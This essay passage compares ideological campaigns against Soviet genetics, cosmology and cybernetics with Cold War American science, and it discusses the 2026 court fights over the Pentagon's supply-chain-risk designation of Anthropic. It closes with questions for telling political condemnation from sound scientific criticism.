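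Physicists later tried to use their prestige from the bomb to rescue genetics. Ichikawa's *"De-Stalinization" of Soviet Science and the Academy of Sciences* describes a letter protesting Lysenko's methods that 94 scientists sent to the Party leadership in October 1955. Seventy were biologists, and the others included Andrei Sakharov and Iakov Zel'dovich, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. Another 203 people signed in February 1956, among them Lavrent'ev, Keldysh, and two of the three mathematicians who had just defended cybernetics in print. The letter had little effect, and the Soviet public did not learn of it until 1987.

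In October 1956 five eminent physicists tried again, asking the Academy to postpone its president's re-election because he had not changed the state of biology or opened a promised institute of genetics. The physicists' and mathematicians' division voted 22 to 12 for the delay, but the Academy's presidium did not accept it. The country's most valued scientists could protect physics but not biology, at least while Khrushchev supported Lysenko.

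The ideological dispute over cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, was quieter. In *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, Kragh (2012) traces Soviet objections to a universe with a beginning back to Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. Nineteenth-century physicists had found that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in a closed system until the system can do no more work. Some argued that an infinitely old universe would have reached that state long ago, so the universe must have had a beginning. Engels thought a beginning implied a God. Soviet philosophers therefore insisted that the universe was infinite and had always existed.

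In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologist, accused Western cosmologists of reviving a "fairy tale" about the world's origin from nothing. He was attacking early versions of what became the big bang theory. Pope Pius XII helped the critics' case in 1951 by announcing that science had confirmed the Creation. But Soviet writers also dismissed the rival steady state theory, in which the universe had no beginning, because it required new matter to appear continually out of nothing.

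Soviet astronomers avoided cosmology, although the authorities never banned it. Between 1934 and 1958, no Soviet scientist published a model of the whole universe like those discussed in the West. Textbooks could describe the equations for such models as mathematics, similar to how Aleksandrov protected mathematical logic. The main Soviet astronomy journal carried no papers on cosmology from 1957 to 1959, then averaged about seven a volume in the 1960s. Zel'dovich, who had won three of the state's highest awards and showed no interest in dialectical materialism, led the revival.

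Chinese radicals made the same accusations during the Cultural Revolution. In 1972 the physicist Fang Lizhi published a paper on the big bang, and over the next few years about thirty papers attacked the theory. One critic called the theory "political opium". The condemnation of cosmology therefore did not depend on Stalin or the Soviet Union, though China also had a ruling party with an official philosophy of nature.

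### Why physics escaped

The attack on Soviet physics began partly as a quarrel between Moscow University and the Academy. Physicists at the university accused colleagues in the Academy of accepting Western idealism, and officials planned a national conference on the matter for early 1949. The Academy's physicists reportedly replied that the bomb depended on the theories under attack. The conference never took place. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, so the physicists were citing a weapon they had not yet built.

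The historian Nikolai Krementsov claims that an arms race in biological weapons would probably have saved the geneticists and exposed the physicists. The career of the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky gives this some support. He was arrested in 1945 and sent to a labour camp. But the nuclear programme needed research on how radiation damages living things, so in 1947 the authorities moved him to a secret laboratory in the Urals. He did this research there as a prisoner while Lysenko's followers were driving geneticists elsewhere from their posts.

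Military value protected particular theories and tools, but not everything that scientists in a useful field wanted to study. Chemists supplied explosives and fuels, but weapons designers could manage without resonance theory, and critics condemned it for describing molecules by combining structures that did not really exist. Similarly, cosmologists used the same equations of relativity as other physicists, but no weapon depended on applying them to the whole universe.

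Cybernetics fits this pattern. Iurii Zhdanov, Andrei's son and the former head of the Party's science department, recalled in 1993 that Stalin had thought cybernetics essential to the mathematics behind rockets. If he remembered correctly, even Stalin's good opinion did not stop the press campaign. But Zhdanov was writing forty years later about his former father-in-law, and no document from the time confirms his account.

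Another historian, Alexei Kojevnikov, gives more credit to the physicists' "skill – or luck" in Stalinist politics. In Gerovitch's summary, Kojevnikov argues that scientists had learned to run their disputes like Party meetings, with public criticism and self-criticism, and to present denunciations as "creative discussions". On this view, a group that understood the procedure could win without having the better science. Paul Josephson adds that sudden reversals of fortune were part of Stalin's arbitrary rule and that the Cold War cannot explain all of them.

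These explanations can be combined. The bomb gave the Academy's physicists an excellent argument, but somebody had to put it to the right official in time. The university physicists also knew the political procedure but lost, which suggests that political skill alone was not enough. Four sciences under one government are too few to measure how much luck mattered.

### American science in the same years

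Gerovitch doubts that "Stalinist science" was a distinct kind of science. He suggests calling it one variety of Cold War science, because American researchers also adapted to a government that wanted weapons and feared disloyalty. Krementsov describes a Soviet system with government control of research priorities, competition between agencies, and restrictions on what scientists could tell one another. Historians of American science describe government money concentrated on defence, secrecy rules and intrusive loyalty checks. Leaders of the National Science Foundation presented basic research sometimes as free of politics and sometimes as vital to national defence, which fits a pattern the sociologist Thomas Gieryn found among scientists generally.

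Gerovitch asks whether pressure from the two governments pushed scientists in roughly the same direction, and he calls his comparison tentative. He recognises that their methods differed, writing that Soviet ideological campaigns "looked nothing like" the withdrawal of a security clearance or the selective funding of research.

Soviet critics condemned the chemist Linus Pauling's resonance theory as idealistic in 1951. The next year the US State Department refused him a passport to attend a scientific meeting in London because it suspected him of communist sympathies. The Soviet and American governments had opposite political reasons, but both made it harder for Pauling's ideas to reach other scientists.

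The comparison between the Soviet Union and the United States is persuasive for research priorities, because in both countries a researcher who could connect a project with defence was more likely to get money. It is much less persuasive for the content of theories. No American agency told chemists that resonance was false, and Pauling won the Nobel Prize in 1954 for work that included it.

### Terror, money and borders

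The most important difference was how severely a scientist who lost could be punished. During Stalin's purges of the 1930s, Soviet police arrested Boris Gerasimovich, director of the Pulkovo Observatory near Leningrad, and he was shot. The physicist Matvei Bronstein was also shot, after being accused of spying and of "resolutely opposing" the use of dialectical materialism in science. In 1954 the American government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He lost his influence on nuclear policy but remained head of a private research institute in Princeton.

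Kragh finds no comparable purge of Soviet astronomers after the war. But people who remembered the 1930s knew which subjects to avoid without any new executions, so the number of arrests in 1948 is a poor measure of how frightened astronomers were.

The number of patrons also mattered, though Gerovitch counts dependence on a dominant government as something the two countries shared. He is right about the most expensive fields, such as nuclear physics. In other fields, an American scientist could turn to a private university, a foundation or a company. Pauling kept his professorship at a private institute in California while officials refused him a passport. A Soviet chemist who offended the government had no independent employer to turn to, because the state owned every laboratory in the country.

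Soviet borders were almost closed to scientists as well. The Soviet Union belonged to only 2 international scientific organisations in 1953, but to 42 by 1956 and 89 by 1960. Soviet astronomers still complained in 1956 that they lacked translations of foreign books on cosmology. George Gamow, one of the main developers of the big bang theory, left the Soviet Union in the 1930s, and a Soviet astronomer later called him an "Americanized apostate". The United States also restricted travel, as Pauling's case shows, but he could read foreign journals and publish his answers to critics.

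Finally, Soviet scientists had no independent court to appeal to. The Military Collegium of the Supreme Court condemned Vavilov in 1941 and cleared him on 20 August 1955, twelve years after his death, when the Party line had already begun to change. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the State Department had no authority to refuse passports because of people's beliefs. The government had to obey the ruling, although it came six years too late for Pauling's meeting.

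### Anthropic and the Pentagon in court

A current dispute shows how much such courts protect against an angry government. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

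Anthropic had both moral and technical reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The dispute was about a contract, not a research finding, but it included a developer's frank assessment of its own product.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged him in two courts under two laws.

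On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the first law concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings.

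The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She found the government's stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. Shortly before the penalties, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

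Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she had still given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves the right to restrict lawful uses. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but not for requiring a company that makes army boots to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

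The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, when it reviewed a designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth had not violated the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

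The two judges in the majority had hinted at their reasoning in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Both concerns also apply to Anthropic's competitors, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out one company. The judges also suggested that distrust of a supplier could justify treating it as a risk. This argument is stronger, since a government can reasonably distrust a supplier without proof of sabotage, but an official could use it against any supplier who criticised him.

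Neither case is necessarily over. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned in its request that the decision would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had overturned pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood at that point.

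Although the result was divided, Anthropic had protection that no Soviet scientist had. It obtained the internal documents behind the formal designation only after suing. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did 149 former judges. The Soviet officials who rejected Anatolii Kitov's computer network in 1960 did not have to justify their decision to a judge, and no rival institute could have supported him in court.

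The protection was also slow and incomplete. Agencies began removing Claude within hours of Trump's order, and Lin's ruling came six months later. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during a war. A company as large as Anthropic can survive a six-month wait, but a small laboratory might not. Judges are also most reluctant to overrule the government on national security, which officials now often cite to justify their decisions about AI.

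### Why the example can mislead

People remember the Soviet campaign against cybernetics because the critics turned out to be wrong. If they had denounced a worthless theory, few historians would have written about the campaign. A reader who knows only the famous cases may therefore conclude that official condemnation is usually mistaken.

Some invented figures show how large this error could be. Suppose governments condemned 50 theories in a century, 40 of them false and 10 sound, and historians wrote books about 8 of the sound theories but only 4 of the false ones. Someone who read all 12 books would think governments had been wrong two-thirds of the time, when the true figure was one in five.

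The record could also be biased in the other direction, by leaving out mistaken condemnations. Scientists abroad kept working on genetics and cybernetics, so it eventually became clear what the Soviet Union had lost. If a government stopped a promising line of research that nobody else was pursuing, historians might never learn that it had been promising. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so the Soviet examples can show how a political condemnation works but not how often condemnations are wrong.

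Some theories that critics call pseudoscience really are pseudoscience, including Lysenko's. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, an Academy commission inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and compared his claims about dairy cattle with the farm's own records. Its findings badly damaged his reputation. The commission could investigate only because Lysenko had lost his political protector, but the records would have contradicted his claims whoever governed the country. Criticism can therefore be sound even when it is made at a politically convenient time.

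People on opposing sides now use Lysenko's name against each other. *Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science* (Saey, 2026) uses his story to warn about proposed American rules that would give political appointees a say over research grants. *Bhattacharya is the New Lysenko*, by the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2025), compares him to Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. By her account, Bhattacharya had accused his opponents of Lysenkoism several times.

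Each side compares itself to the persecuted geneticists, which it can do whether or not it is right about the science. The comparison also leads to exaggeration. Rasmussen writes that Lysenko's methods prolonged the Soviet famines of the 1930s, but the worst of them came in 1932 and 1933, before he took charge of the agricultural academy in 1938. Saey's comparison is more specific because it concerns who decides what scientists may study. But an appointee who refuses a grant has much less power than Lysenko had, since the applicant can seek money elsewhere and keep criticising the appointee.

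### Telling political condemnation from sound criticism

Four questions can help a reader judge an attack on a field of research without first settling who is right:

1. Does the critic describe the theory in a way its supporters would recognise?
2. Would the critic make the same objection if a political ally had proposed the theory?
3. Can the critic say what evidence would answer the objection?
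4. Can supporters reply publicly without risking their jobs or their freedom?

The questions work better on arguments than on people, because the same critic may make one good objection and one bad one. An objection gives little reason to reject a theory if it misdescribes the theory, depends on who proposed the theory, or could be maintained whatever the evidence showed, though the theory may still be false for other reasons. If supporters cannot safely reply, outsiders should not treat their silence as agreement.

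Soviet cosmology is a good case to try them on, because astronomers heard both political and scientific objections to the same theory. In December 1948 a conference of astronomers and physicists in Leningrad passed a resolution against the "reactionary and idealistic" theory of the expanding universe. It said the theory promoted "clericalism", meaning the influence of the Church. This described the theory poorly. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed a big bang, was a Catholic priest, but he held that his theory left materialists free to deny God, and Gamow was not a Christian.

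The critics of the expanding universe were fairly consistent, since they rejected the idea even when it came from a Soviet citizen. The Soviet scientist Aleksandr Friedmann had shown in 1922 that Einstein's equations allowed the universe to expand. When the physicist Dmitrii Ivanenko pointed this out at the conference, others rebuked him. The critics' main objection was that the idea conflicted with official doctrine.

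They did much worse on evidence. Light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red end of the spectrum, which was the main reason for thinking that the universe was expanding. The conference told cosmologists to find a materialist explanation of this redshift to replace the Western one, so it had chosen the answer before anyone had done the research. A cosmologist who disagreed would also have remembered what happened to Gerasimovich and Bronstein.

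The astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian reached a conclusion that suited the Party, but he gave better reasons. He accepted that the observed part of the universe was expanding, but objected to extending this to the whole universe, or back to a beginning, because such models assumed that matter was spread evenly on the largest scales. Observed matter was spread very unevenly, and he thought there were too few data to show that it evened out farther away. Some Western astronomers had the same doubts.

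Ambartsumian had reasons for caution. In 1938 a science writer had called him a "cleverly masked enemy of Marxism-Leninism", and he joined the Party two years later. An outsider could not have been sure how freely he was speaking. But his objection described the theory fairly, did not depend on who had proposed it, and was open to new evidence. Some of that evidence came in 1965, when American radio astronomers reported faint radiation coming almost equally from every direction, which suggested that the early universe had been hot, dense and very even. Ambartsumian's criticism was sound when he made it, although later observations went against him.
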